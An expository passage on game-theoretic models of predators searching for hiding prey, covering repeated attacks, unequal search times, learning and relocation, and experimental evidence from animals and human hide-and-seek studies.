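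In this example, the predator's choice between searching and waiting in ambush depends on the capture probabilities and does not change over time. The prey chooses its feeding place again each day, so the predator learns nothing from the previous day's failed search. More feeding places make searching less attractive. With ten feeding places, each with a capture probability of 1/2, a search succeeds only 5% of the time, and waiting at the water is better even if nine out of ten ambushes fail.

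## Choosing a hiding place when being found leads to a chase

Prey that a predator has found may still get away, and its chances depend on where it was hiding. If it always hides where escape is easiest, the predator knows where to look. If it varies its hiding place, the predator will often look in the wrong one, but the prey will sometimes be hiding where escape is harder.

In 2014 Gal and Casas modelled this dilemma as a game in *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*. The prey picks one of n hiding places, and the predator searches k of them. If the prey is somewhere else, it survives. If the predator finds it at place i, a chase follows, and the predator catches it with probability pᵢ. If the prey escapes, the game ends and the prey wins. Both animals know k and all the capture probabilities. The payoff is the probability that the predator finds and catches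 the prey.

In the two-burrow case of this game, the prey chooses between the burrows at random if the predator gets one look, and always hides in the safer burrow if the predator gets two. With any number of places and looks, the prey still needs only these two kinds of plan.

### The solution and its proof

Number the places so that p₁ is the smallest capture probability, and let λ = 1/(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), as in the game with one look. Then

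value = min(kλ, p₁).

Each term is the predator's highest chance of success against one of the prey's plans. If the prey hides as it would against a single look, using place i with probability λ/pᵢ, each look succeeds with probability λ and k looks succeed with probability kλ. If the prey always uses place 1, the predator succeeds with probability at most p₁, however many looks it has. The prey can choose whichever plan gives the predator the lower chance.

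To show that the prey can do no better, let rᵢ be the probability that the predator's k looks include place i. The predator catches prey hiding at place i with probability rᵢpᵢ, so it can guarantee an overall probability of at least v if rᵢ is at least v/pᵢ for every place. This is possible if the values v/pᵢ add up to no more than k and none of them exceeds 1. Both conditions hold when v is the smaller of kλ and p₁, because the sum is v/λ, which is at most k, and each v/pᵢ is at most v/p₁, which is at most 1.

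Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) prove in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* that the predator can always turn these separate probabilities into a random choice of k places. A simple way starts by raising some of the probabilities, if necessary, so that they add up to k, while keeping each at most 1. The predator then divides a line of length k into segments, one of length rᵢ for each place i. It picks a random point in the first unit of the line and marks the points 1, 2, …, k − 1 units further along, then looks in the places whose segments contain these k points. No segment is longer than 1, so the points fall in k different places.

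The proof also holds if pᵢ is below 1 because the predator overlooks prey rather than because prey escapes, as long as the predator never looks in the same place twice. Bahamondes and Dahan use these probabilities for the chance that an inspector notices hidden goods.

### Four hiding places

*Prey should hide more randomly when a predator attacks more persistently* (Gal, Alpern and Casas, 2015) gives an example with capture probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Adding their reciprocals gives 1/λ = 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.83, so λ is about 0.078. The prey should switch from one plan to the other when kλ reaches p₁ = 0.2, at k = 0.2/λ, or about 2.57 looks.

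| Looks | If the prey spreads out | If it always uses place 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.2 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.2 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Against one or two looks, the prey should use the four places with probabilities of 39%, 26%, 19% and 16%. A predator with two looks should include them with probabilities of 78%, 52%, 39% and 31%. The method with the line gives it this plan:

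| Places searched | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 23/77 |
| 1 and 3 | 30/77 |
| 1 and 4 | 7/77 |
| 2 and 4 | 17/77 |

A third look changes the prey's behaviour completely. It should now always be in place 1, and the predator should always look there. But the predator cannot neglect the other places, or the prey would move to one of them. It has to include place 2 at least two thirds of the time, place 3 at least half the time and place 4 at least two fifths of the time. One way to do so is to search place 1 and leave out one of the other three at random. (The condition that Gal and colleagues give for the predator in this case is stricter than it needs to be. Bahamondes and Dahan have the right one.)

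A fourth look gains the predator nothing, since it already finds the prey every time. Only a better chance in the chase would help.

The prey has to know roughly how many looks to expect. If it prepares for two and the predator has three, its risk is 23.4% instead of 20%. The opposite mistake increases the risk more. If the prey prepares for three looks by staying in place 1 and the predator has only two, its risk is 20% instead of 15.6%.

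### What makes one place good enough

The threshold can also be written as

p₁/λ = 1 + p₁/p₂ + … + p₁/pₙ.

The safest place adds one look to the threshold, and every other place adds a fraction of a look, which is smaller for more dangerous places. If all the places are equally safe, the threshold is n, the number of places, so the prey should spread out unless the predator can search everywhere. If one place is far safer than the rest, the threshold is barely above 1, so the prey should always hide in that place if the predator has at least two looks.

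Extra hiding places may therefore help the prey very little. Adding a fifth place with a capture probability of 0.5 to the example raises the threshold from 2.57 to 2.97. A predator with three looks is still above the threshold, so the new place does not help the prey. But halving the capture probability at place 1 would cut the prey's risk from 20% to 10%. Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues also conclude, in *Counterintuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budgets*, that differences in protection between sites matter more than the number of sites.

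The prey has only one optimal plan when k is below the threshold, and also when k is above it unless several places tie for safest. If k is exactly at the threshold, spreading out and staying in the safest place are equally good. An example is when the predator has three looks and the four places have capture probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

### Several things to hide

Bahamondes and Dahan extend the game to a hider with several items. For example, a criminal organisation might store illegal goods in several warehouses. Each warehouse has a limited capacity, and the police can inspect only some of them. The police want to find as many items as possible on average.

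With one item and one inspection, both sides favour the warehouse where inspections fail most often. This can change when the hider has more items. Suppose four warehouses can each hold one item, with the same probabilities as before (0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5). If the hider has three items and the police can make two inspections, the hider always puts an item in the first warehouse and the police never look there.

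The reason is that the hider would like to put even more in the first warehouse but has no room. An inspection there finds 0.2 items on average. The hider has to spread the other two items among the other three warehouses, and does best by making an inspection of any of them find 0.255 items on average. The police therefore divide their two inspections among those three, with probabilities of 85%, 64% and 51%, and find about 0.51 items on average. If the hider had only two items, it could make the average find the same at all four warehouses, and the police would again inspect the first one most often.

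### When some places take longer to search

Alpern and Lee let search times differ between places, rather than assuming they are all equal. Place i takes time tᵢ, and the searcher can search any set of places whose times add up to at most k. If the searcher knows the probability hᵢ that the hider is at place i, searching there adds hᵢpᵢ to its chance of success. It therefore wants the set with the largest sum of hᵢpᵢ that it can search within time k.

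This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of items to carry. Searching the places with the most value per hour first does not always give the highest total value. If a searcher with four hours starts with a one-hour place worth 2, it no longer has time for a four-hour place worth 5.

Alpern and Lee solve an example with four places and k = 7:

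| Search time | Capture probability | Probability that the hider is there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 12/23 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 8/23 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 3/23 |

The searcher has time to search the first place alone, the last place alone, or the two middle places together. It has no reason to search only one of the middle places, so the hider should prefer the one with the lower capture probability. This leaves three possible hiding places, and the searcher can search only one of them. The formula for a single look therefore gives a capture probability of 1/(1/0.1 + 1/0.15 + 1/0.4) = 6/115, or about 5.2%. The hider chooses among the three places, and the searcher among its three options, with probabilities 12/23, 8/23 and 3/23.

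The hider sometimes uses the place with a capture probability of 0.4 but never the one with 0.2. This is because searching the 0.4 place takes all the searcher's time, whereas the searcher can search the 0.2 place and still have time to search a better hiding place.

Finding the best set exactly can take very long when there are many places, but fast methods can get arbitrarily close to it. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, prove that the same holds for optimal strategies in the whole game. One of their algorithms repeatedly finds a good reply to the current hiding probabilities and shifts those probabilities towards places that the reply handles badly. They tested it on the standard box game with five and ten boxes. When they asked for strategies within 10% of the optimum, the average error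 was below 0.6%.

### More time does not always mean fewer hiding places

In the original game, extra looks can only push the hider from spreading out to using one place. With unequal search times the change is less orderly. Alpern and Lee consider five places that take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of time to search and have capture probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Place 5 is the best in both respects. The hider's optimal probabilities depend on the searcher's total time as follows:

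| Total time | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/11 | 3/11 | 6/11 | 3/55 ≈ 0.0545 |
| 7 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/15 ≈ 0.0667 |
| 9 | 0 | 3/37 | 4/37 | 6/37 | 24/37 | 18/185 ≈ 0.0973 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

(Alpern and Lee's own table gives 18/185 as 0.0943, which is a slip.)

With 5 or 6 units, the searcher can search only one of the three best places (3, 4 and 5), so the hider chooses among them as if the searcher had only one look. With 7 or 8 units, the searcher can search both 3 and 4 but not both 4 and 5, so the hider uses only places 4 and 5. With 9 units, the hider uses four places instead of two, and the probability that it hides in place 5 falls from 67% to 65%.

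The searcher can now search places 4 and 5 together, so a hider who used only those two could do no better than a 10% risk, by always being in place 5. But a searcher who goes to place 5 has 4 units left, which is enough for only one of places 2, 3 and 4. The hider takes advantage of this by using all three occasionally, which lowers its risk to 9.73%. The searcher can hold it to that figure with the following plan:

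| Places searched | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 17/37 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 11/37 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 8/37 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1/37 |

With one more unit of time, the searcher can always search place 5 and toss a coin to decide whether to add places 1 and 4 or places 2 and 3. The hider then faces a risk of at least 10% in every place, so it may as well stay in place 5.

Alpern and Lee give a general test for when this happens. To hold the hider to the capture probability of the best place, the searcher must search that place every time. The test is whether the time left over is enough to guarantee the same probability against a hider who uses only the other places. With 9 units of time in total, the 4 left over guarantee only 9.2%, but with 10 units, the 5 left over guarantee at least 10%.

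### Many places of two types

A building may have hundreds of hiding places but only a few types. Alpern and Lee imagine police looking for a fugitive in an apartment complex, where a small room is quicker to search than a parking lot and harder to escape from. They solve the game for *a* places of the first type, each of which takes 1 unit of time to search, with capture probability *p*, and *b* places of the second type, each of which takes *τ* units, with capture probability *q*.

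The fugitive should make each unit of search time equally productive for the police. If he hides in a random room with probability y and in a random parking area otherwise, a unit of time spent on rooms succeeds with probability yp/a, and a unit spent on parking areas with probability (1 − y)q/(bτ). These are equal when

y = aq/(aq + bpτ),

and the value is then pqk/(aq + bpτ).

Suppose a fugitive can hide in one of 12 rooms, which each take 1 unit of time to search and have a capture probability of 0.6, or in one of 4 parking areas, which each take 3 units and have a capture probability of 0.3. The fugitive should choose a random room with probability 1/3 and a random parking area otherwise. If the police have 9 units of time, they should search 2 random parking areas and 3 random rooms. They then catch a fugitive in a parking area with probability 2/4 × 0.3 and one in a room with probability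 3/12 × 0.6, both of which equal 15%.

While the police have less than 18 units of time, the fugitive's probabilities do not depend on how much they have, so he need not know the exact amount. With 18 units, the police can search all the parking areas and half the rooms, which gives them a 30% chance of catching him wherever he is. If they have more time than that, he should hide only in the parking areas. Alpern and Lee conjecture that there is always a single switch of this kind.

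The formula also holds only if the searcher's time divides up suitably. With 5 units of time, the police can search at most one parking area. A fugitive who always hides in one of the parking areas then has a risk of 7.5%, lower than the 8.3% the formula gives.

### Learning from an escape

An animal may not know how good a hiding place is until it has had to escape from it. Alpern and Lee ask whether an elk that has escaped its pursuers through deep forest should hide there again or somewhere else. In their model there are two places, and each has a capture probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. The two values are equally likely, and neither animal knows which applies to which place. The predator searches one place. If it finds the prey but fails to catch it, both animals choose again for a second and final round. If it searches the wrong place in either round, the prey wins.

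At the start, both places have an average capture probability of 1/2, and each animal can only choose at random. An escape is twice as likely from a place where the capture probability is 1/3 as from one where it is 2/3. After an escape, the probability that the place is the safer kind therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its estimated capture probability falls to

2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The estimate for the other place is still 1/2, so the second round is a game with one look and capture probabilities of 4/9 and 1/2. Its value is 1/(9/4 + 2) = 4/17, and both animals should return to the first place with probability (4/17)/(4/9) = 9/17, or about 53%.

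The predator catches the prey in the first round with probability 1/4. The prey escapes from a chase, also with probability 1/4, and the predator then succeeds with probability 4/17. The predator therefore wins with probability 1/4 + (1/4)(4/17) = 21/68, or about 30.9%.

Alpern and Lee prove that both animals should return more than half the time, whatever the two possible capture probabilities are. How much more depends on how informative an escape is. If the capture probability were either 0.1 or 0.9, a single escape would lower its estimate from 0.5 to 0.18, and both animals should return about 74% of the time.

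*A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey* reports that having to learn the capture probabilities favours the prey. In the small game, whether this is true depends on what learning is compared with. If both places were known to have a capture probability of exactly 1/2, the animals would learn nothing from an escape and the predator would win 31.25% of the time, so learning helps the prey slightly. But if both animals knew the true capture probabilities from the start, the predator would win only 29.9% of the time on average, so having to learn them hurts the prey. Prey that knows one place is safer can use it more often, and this helps the prey more than the same knowledge helps the predator.

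## Repeated attacks and changes of hiding place

In the game with the elk, prey that escapes has to survive at most one more attack. *Prey Should Hide More Randomly When Predator Attacks More Persistently* (Gal, Alpern and Casas, 2015) removes this limit. After each escape, the predator tries again with probability β, called its persistence. Otherwise it gives up and the prey wins.

Each round follows the rules of the single-chase game, with n hiding places, k looks and a capture probability pᵢ at place i. If the predator searches the wrong places, the prey wins immediately. The payoff is the probability that the predator eventually catches the prey. When β = 0, the predator never attacks again. In the ambush games where a searcher always starts again after an escape, β is 1.

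In the model, neither animal chooses β. A real predator's decision to give up depends on its hunger, the other prey available and the terrain. Gal and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaf litter reduced second pursuits almost to zero.

### Reducing many chases to one

Let v be the value of the whole game. A predator that finds the prey at place i wins at once with probability pᵢ. With probability (1 − pᵢ)β, the prey escapes and the predator tries again. Both animals are then back where they started, in a game with value v. Finding the prey at place i therefore gives the predator an overall chance of

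qᵢ = pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)βv.

Putting qᵢ in place of pᵢ turns the repeated game into a game with one chase, which has a known solution:

v = min(k/(1/q₁ + … + 1/qₙ), q₁),

where place 1 is again the safest. The first term applies if the prey spreads out and the second if it always uses place 1.

The unknown v is on both sides, because each qᵢ depends on it. If the prey spreads out, the equation becomes

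v/q₁ + … + v/qₙ = k.

Every term on the left rises with v, so there is only one solution, which is easy to find by trial and error. The prey then uses place i with probability v/(kqᵢ), and the predator includes that place in its search with probability v/qᵢ. If the prey always uses place 1, then v = p₁ + (1 − p₁)βv, which gives

v = p₁/(1 − β(1 − p₁)).

Each animal can keep its probabilities the same in every round. If one does, the other can do no better by changing its choice from round to round than by repeating its best single choice.

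### Three looks at four places

Take the four places with capture probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a predator with three looks. With only one chase, the prey should always hide in place 1. The table shows the predator's chance of success against each of the prey's plans as persistence rises:

| Persistence β | If the prey spreads out | If it always uses place 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
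| 0 | 0.234 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.274 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.469 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 1 | 0.506 |

The prey's best plan changes when β is about 0.469. Just below this value, the prey should always be in place 1, and just above it, the prey should use the four places with probabilities of 33%, 26%, 22% and 19%. Further increases in persistence make little difference, and at β = 1 the probabilities are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%.

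The switching point comes from the number of looks the predator needs to make place 1 the prey's best choice. With persistence, this threshold is the sum over all places of

p₁/(pᵢ(1 − β) + p₁β).

At β = 0.469 the four terms are 1, 0.79, 0.65 and 0.56, and add up to 3. The threshold rises from 2.57 looks at β = 0 to 4 at β = 1. A predator with one or two looks is always below the threshold, so the prey should spread out whatever the persistence.

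Gal and colleagues also consider nine hiding places with capture probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. By their formula, the switch occurs at a persistence of about 0.12 when the predator has three looks and about 0.85 when it has six.

### Why looks and persistence have opposite effects

Extra looks and extra persistence both give the predator more chances, but they have opposite effects on where the prey should hide. An extra look makes the prey easier to find if it spreads its choices across the hiding places, so being hard to catch becomes more important. Persistence makes an escape less valuable, because another attack may follow. Prey in place 1 survives 80% of chases, but if the predator always looks there and never gives up, the prey will eventually be caught. Prey that spreads its choices may end the hunt by being elsewhere when the predator looks.

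The places also differ less when the predator persists. With a single chase, a predator that finds the prey in place 4 is 2.5 times as likely to win as one that finds it in place 1. With three looks and β = 1, its chances of eventually winning are 0.75 for place 4 and 0.60 for place 1, a ratio of 1.25.

This result depends on the rule that the predator gives up after searching the wrong places. Suppose instead that it tries again with probability β after any failure. Failing to find the prey then still leaves it with a chance of βv, and finding the prey at place i gives it

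βv + pᵢ(1 − βv).

The predator now gets βv wherever it looks, and finding the prey adds an amount proportional to pᵢ, as in the game with one chase. The prey should therefore hide, and the predator should search, as they would in that game, whatever the value of β. Persistence makes the prey hide more randomly only if the predator is more likely to try again after a failed chase than after a failed search.

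### When the prey cannot go back

A seal that escapes from a predator at one breathing hole may avoid that hole afterwards. Gal and colleagues test the effect of such a rule in a two-round game with the same four places. The predator looks once in each round and always tries again after the first escape, but not after the second.

If the prey may return to the place it has used, the second round is the ordinary game with one look, which the predator wins with probability 0.078. Otherwise only three places remain, and the predator knows which one is excluded. It then wins the second round with probability 0.128 if the prey has used place 1, but only 0.092 if the prey has used place 4.

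Adding the chance of success in the second round to each capture probability, as before, gives the solution for the first round:

| Place | qᵢ if return is possible | Prey's probability | qᵢ if return is impossible | Prey's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 35.5% | 0.302 | 33.1% |
| 2 | 0.355 | 26.3% | 0.374 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 0.447 | 20.9% | 0.458 | 21.8% |
| 4 | 0.539 | 17.3% | 0.546 | 18.3% |

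The rule raises the predator's overall chance from 0.093 to 0.100. The rule could not have lowered this chance, because it only takes options away from the prey. It also makes the prey use place 1 less often in the first round, since a prey that hides there can no longer use the best place in the second.

Even without the rule, the prey should hide in place 1 less often in the first round than in the second, when it should hide there with probability 39%. This is because a place that is easy to escape from is most valuable when no further attack can follow.

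### Danger on the way to a new place

In the models described so far, prey that escapes always reaches its next hiding place safely. Alpern, Gal and Casas, with Viciano Lee, dropped this assumption in 2019 in *A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey*. In their model, prey that escapes can stay where it is or move. If it moves, the predator may catch it on the way, with a probability that depends on the terrain.

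A stochastic game passes through a series of states, and the players' choices affect which state comes next. Here the place the prey has just escaped from matters because it determines how dangerous each move is. Each place can have its own value, instead of a single value v for every new attack.

The paper reports that making relocation more dangerous can sometimes make the prey relocate more often. A simpler game than the paper's shows how this can happen. There are two equally safe places, and the prey has just escaped from one of them. The predator has one look. If the prey moves, the predator catches it on the way with probability r, wherever it intends to look. A predator that finds the prey in a hiding place wins with probability q. The predator's chances are:

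| | Prey stays | Prey moves |
|---|---|---|
| Predator looks in old place | q | r |
| Predator looks in new place | 0 | r + (1 − r)q |

Let m be the probability that the prey moves. The danger on the way adds mr to the predator's chance wherever it looks, so it does not affect the choice between the two places. A look in the old place adds (1 − m)q, and a look in the new one adds m(1 − r)q. These are equal when

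m = 1/(2 − r).

This probability rises with r. With q = 1/2, the solution is as follows:

| Danger of moving | Prey moves | Predator looks in old place | Predator wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 44% |
| Above 0.5 | Never | Always | 50% |

When the move is dangerous, fewer of the prey that attempt it reach the new place, so the predator gains less by looking there. The predator therefore watches the old place more, which makes staying more dangerous too. The prey has to move more often to keep the predator from looking only in the old place. Once r exceeds q, moving is worse than staying even if the predator is certain to look in the old place, so the prey should stay.

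Added danger never helps the prey in this game. As r rises towards 1/2, the prey moves more often, but its chance of survival falls from 75% to 50%.

The possibility of further attacks makes leaving worthwhile at higher levels of danger. If each place has capture probability p and the predator persists with probability β, the formula for m does not change, because q cancels out of it. However, the prey should now move sometimes whenever r is below

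p/(1 − β(1 − p)),

which is the chance that the predator eventually catches prey that always stays put. With p = 1/2, this limit is 1/2 if there are no further attacks and 2/3 if β is 1/2. If the predator never gives up after an escape, the limit is 1, so the prey should sometimes move unless the journey is certain to be fatal.

The danger of moving between places can also offset what the prey learns from an escape. In Alpern and Lee's example, which has no such danger, the prey should return to the same place 53% of the time, because its estimated capture probability there has fallen from 1/2 to 4/9. If the predator had a 1/9 chance of catching the prey on the way to the other place, the prey should return only half the time. If that chance were higher, up to 4/9, the prey should return less than half the time.

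When the prey has a choice of routes, it can even do best by taking the more dangerous one most often. Suppose it can stay put or go to either of two other places, by routes with dangers of 10% and 20%, and q is 1/2 everywhere. To make all three places equally attractive to the predator, the prey should choose each with probability proportional to 1/(1 − r). It then stays 30% of the time, takes the safer route 33% and the more dangerous route 37%. The predator looks at the end of the dangerous route only 14% of the time, which compensates the prey for the risk of getting there. If the danger on that route rose above about 29%, the prey should never use it.

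### Moving after seeing where the searcher is going

A hider may also have a reason to move before the searcher finds it. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route*, published in March 2026, the hider hides a treasure in one of several places, and the seeker visits them one after another. The payoff is the distance the seeker travels before finding the treasure. After a fixed number of stops, the hider sees which places the seeker has visited and in what order. It may then move the treasure once, to a place the seeker has not visited, at a cost of c.

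Seeing the start of the searcher's route helps the hider only if the hider could not have predicted it. If both players have a single best choice in the game where the hider cannot move, the hider already knows the route and gains nothing from being able to move. This can happen when all the hiding places lie on a straight line from the searcher's starting point.

The paper's main example has one place near the seeker's starting point, at a distance of 1, and two far places, each at a distance of about 2.24. Each far place is 1.41 from the near one, and the far places are 2 apart. If the hider cannot move the treasure, it should put it in one of the far places about 96% of the time. Half the time, the seeker should go to the near place first. Otherwise it should visit both far places before the near one. The seeker then travels an average distance of 3.33 to find the treasure.

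Now suppose the hider sees the first stop and can then move the treasure, which reduces its payoff by 1, but the seeker doesn't know this. If the seeker starts at one far place, the hider knows that the seeker will go to the other far place next. The seeker would find a treasure there after travelling 4.24. Moving it to the near place raises this distance to 5.65, a net gain of 0.41 for the hider. If the seeker starts at the near place, the hider cannot tell which far place comes next, so it has no reason to move the treasure. The hider can benefit from moving about a quarter of the time, so it gains about 0.10 on average, or 3%.

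The paper gives a higher figure for a seeker who cannot change its route, with the average rising from 3.33 to 3.65. In a second example with six places, it rises from 8.03 to 10.77. These figures overstate the value of seeing one stop, because the calculation lets the hider choose the best move against the seeker's whole route, including the part the hider has not seen.

The paper's separate measure of the value of information avoids this problem but is very conservative. It scores each move by the worst route that fits what the hider has seen. For each original hiding place, it then includes only the gain on the route where the information helps least. In the three-place example this measure is zero, even though the hider gains 0.10 on average.

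The paper proves that this measure falls to zero once the penalty for moving exceeds the greatest extra distance that moving could add to any route the seeker might use. In the three-place example, that distance is 2.

Another proposition states that the information can never become more valuable if the hider receives it later. The proof accounts for the hider having fewer places to move to, but not for it having learned more about the route. Suppose the four hiding places are the corners of a square, and the seeker starts at one corner and tosses a coin to decide which way round to go. The first stop is the starting corner, so the hider learns the direction only at the second. If the treasure is in the corner opposite the start, the hider can then move it to the last corner on the route and add a whole side to the search.

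A seeker who knows that the hider may move the treasure can adapt its route. For the three-place example, the paper reports that this lowers the average distance from 3.65 to 2.91. The average should not fall below the 3.33 of the ordinary game, because the hider can ignore the option to move. The figure is too low because the paper chooses the rest of the seeker's route separately for each original hiding place, as if the seeker learned after the first stop where the treasure was. If the penalty for moving is so high that the hider never moves, the average should return to 3.33, but the paper's figure for this seeker falls to 2.41.

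If the seeker knows that the hider may move the treasure but does not learn where it was, the solution to the same example is about 3.35. After starting at one far place, the seeker goes to the near place next about 15% of the time, instead of never. This makes the near place less safe, so a hider with a treasure in the other far place should move it only about a quarter of the time. The option to move then adds less than 1% to the average search.

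## How animals and people hide and search

Biologists could in principle test these models, which predict, for example, that prey should spread out more among their hiding places when their predator is more persistent. A test would need a map of the hiding places, the chance of escape from each, and a record of where the prey went after each attack. When Gal and colleagues published the prediction in 2015, they searched extensively but found no predator and prey for which anyone had mapped the hiding places precisely enough.

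### The wasp and the leafminer

The best-documented case they found takes place inside an apple leaf. A leafminer is a caterpillar that lives within the leaf and eats its inner tissue. Its feeding leaves white spots of a couple of square millimetres, where only the leaf's translucent skin is intact. Gal and colleagues call these spots windows, and one caterpillar can easily have more than a hundred. A parasitic wasp attacks the caterpillar by stabbing its ovipositor, a sharp egg-laying tube, through a window, because the rest of the mine is too tough to pierce.

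The hunt follows the repeated-attack model fairly closely. When the wasp lands, the leaf vibrates and the caterpillar stops feeding. The wasp then explores one window after another with its antennae, and each exploration counts as a look. If it senses the caterpillar, it stabs, and the stab counts as a chase. The caterpillar may escape to another window, and the wasp then either tries again or gives up. Gal and colleagues leave out that a large caterpillar can be under several windows at once and that a wasp occasionally overlooks one.

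This case supports the prediction's assumption that a predator is more likely to try again after a failed chase than after a failed search. An escaping caterpillar shakes the leaf, and the vibrations prompt the wasp to keep hunting. A wasp that finds nothing under a window presumably has no such cue to continue.

The prediction is harder to test. After many stabs, the caterpillar is equally likely to flee to any window. The model predicts this if all the windows are equally safe, but it then predicts the same even spread however persistent the wasp is, unless the wasp can check every window. The observation therefore doesn't show that persistence makes the caterpillar hide more randomly. A caterpillar that was just thrashing in alarm might also end up at any window. A proper test would need windows that differ in safety and wasps that differ in persistence.

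### Prey under repeated attack

Gal and colleagues found fewer than a dozen studies of how prey responds to repeated attacks. Most used lizards or grasshoppers, with a human as the predator. As the attacks continued, some animals fled further, some moved to better cover, and some waited longer before coming out. Lizards that ran into rock crevices got cold, and grasshoppers that hid low on grass stems could not reach their food.

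Moving to better cover doesn't necessarily contradict the model, even though persistence in the model makes prey use its safest place less often. Prey in the model has no reason to avoid that place except that the predator may look there, whereas a real lizard also has to keep warm, so it may save the crevice for serious danger. The studies show that prey responds to persistence, but they don't test the game, because the experimenters did not map the available hiding places and let the animals escape.

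Cockroaches flee in more random directions when attacks are more persistent. Gal and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the predator to learn. However, this evidence is about the direction of flight, not the choice of hiding place, and the predator in their model already knows the prey's probabilities, so it has nothing to learn.

Seals are a more promising case. Polar bears and Inuit hunters may wait for hours beside a breathing hole in the ice. A seal breathes out before surfacing, and the bubbles disturb the water, which may trick the hunter into striking too early. The seal must then reach another hole before its oxygen runs out, or wait for the hunter to leave. Researchers have mapped the holes and found about two or three per square kilometre. But Gal and colleagues found very little information about how often hunters move between holes, so they could not model the hunt.

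### Egrets and goldfish

Most foraging experiments let only the predator or only the prey adjust its behaviour. In *Playing the waiting game*, Katz, Abramsky and colleagues (2010) let both adjust. They put a little egret, a small heron, in a covered enclosure with three pools. Each pool had 15 goldfish, a place for them to hide, and an open area with food. The egret could walk from pool to pool, and every day the researchers replaced the fish it had eaten.

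The fish spent 65.4% of their time in the open when there was no egret and 2.09% when there was one. After an egret left a pool, they stayed under cover for an average of 20.31 minutes. Katz and colleagues had predicted that an egret would catch the most fish if it came back just as the fish emerged. The egrets returned after 21.09 minutes on average, and the most productive return time was 18.6 minutes. Neither figure differs significantly from this prediction.

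This is good evidence that a predator can adjust to its prey, but the experiment only resembles a search game. The egret knows where the fish are and has to decide when to return. The fish also need to eat, so the contest isn't zero-sum. A search game would also predict how much each side should vary its timing. If an egret came back after exactly 21 minutes every time, the fish could learn to stay hidden until it had come and gone. The averages don't show whether either side was unpredictable. They also don't test the square root law, which describes how a predator should shift from cruising to ambush during a single search.

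Some newer work still uses simulated animals. *Nash equilibrium of attack and defense behaviors between predators and prey* (Ichijo, Kawamura and Nakamura, 2025) models a predator and its prey on a grid. Each can sense how far away the other is, but not in which direction, and can respond by stopping, keeping its speed or doubling it. If both can sense each other from two squares away, each should double its speed 36% of the time, keep it 50% of the time and stop 14% of the time.

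These predictions depend heavily on the details of the model. When the prey could sense the predator from further away than the predator could sense the prey, the prey's best response was to freeze if the encounter lasted one step, but to flee if it could last two. Ichijo and colleagues regard fleeing as the more realistic result. To test such a model, an experimenter would first have to measure how far away each animal can sense the other and how long encounters last.

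### Four boxes in a row

Hide-and-seek is much easier to test in people than in animals, because experimenters can tell people the rules. In the 1990s, the economist Ariel Rubinstein and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Dana Heller asked people to imagine four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. One player hid a prize in a box, and the other could open only one box. Both knew the labels and their order.

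The labels do not affect anyone's chances of winning, so each player should choose every box with probability 1/4. The seeker then wins 25% of the time. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, collected the results of this experiment and five variations. In two of these, the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid, which swaps the players' aims. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen hider and seeker would pick the same box:

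| Boxes | Object | Hiders' choices (%) | Seekers' choices (%) | Same box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, A | Prize | 9, 36, 40, 15 | 13, 31, 45, 11 | 32% |
| A, B, A, A (unpaid) | Prize | 16, 18, 44, 22 | 16, 19, 54, 11 | 32% |
| A, A, B, A | Prize | 22, 35, 19, 25 | 13, 51, 21, 15 | 28% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Prize | 25, 22, 36, 18 | 20, 18, 48, 14 | 29% |
| A, A, B, A | Mine | 24, 39, 18, 18 | 29, 36, 14, 22 | 27% |
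| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mine | 18, 20, 44, 17 | 19, 25, 36, 19 | 27% |

Each version had 50 to 189 hiders and 62 to 85 seekers. In 10 of the 12 groups, the choices differed significantly from an even split.

The favourite box was always an inner one without a distinctive label, either the inner A or, in the numbered rows, box 3. Rubinstein and Tversky considered this the box that stood out least, which is presumably why hiders chose it. But seekers chose it even more often when there was a prize, so the hiders would have done better to choose at random.

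Rubinstein and his colleagues concluded that the players had done "little or no strategic thinking". They had also wondered whether seekers do well because the hider moves first, which might make it easier for a seeker to imagine the hider's choice. The mine games, in which the hider wanted the seeker to choose the same box, suggest otherwise. In those games the hiders favoured the inner box more than the seekers did, and the hiders did better than chance.

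### Levels of reasoning

Crawford and Iriberri thought such a regular pattern probably came from people who were thinking strategically. They explained it with a level-k model, in which people reason a limited number of steps ahead. The model starts with an imaginary level-0 player who picks boxes that stand out, whether hiding or seeking. In the row A, B, A, A, these are the B and the two ends. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

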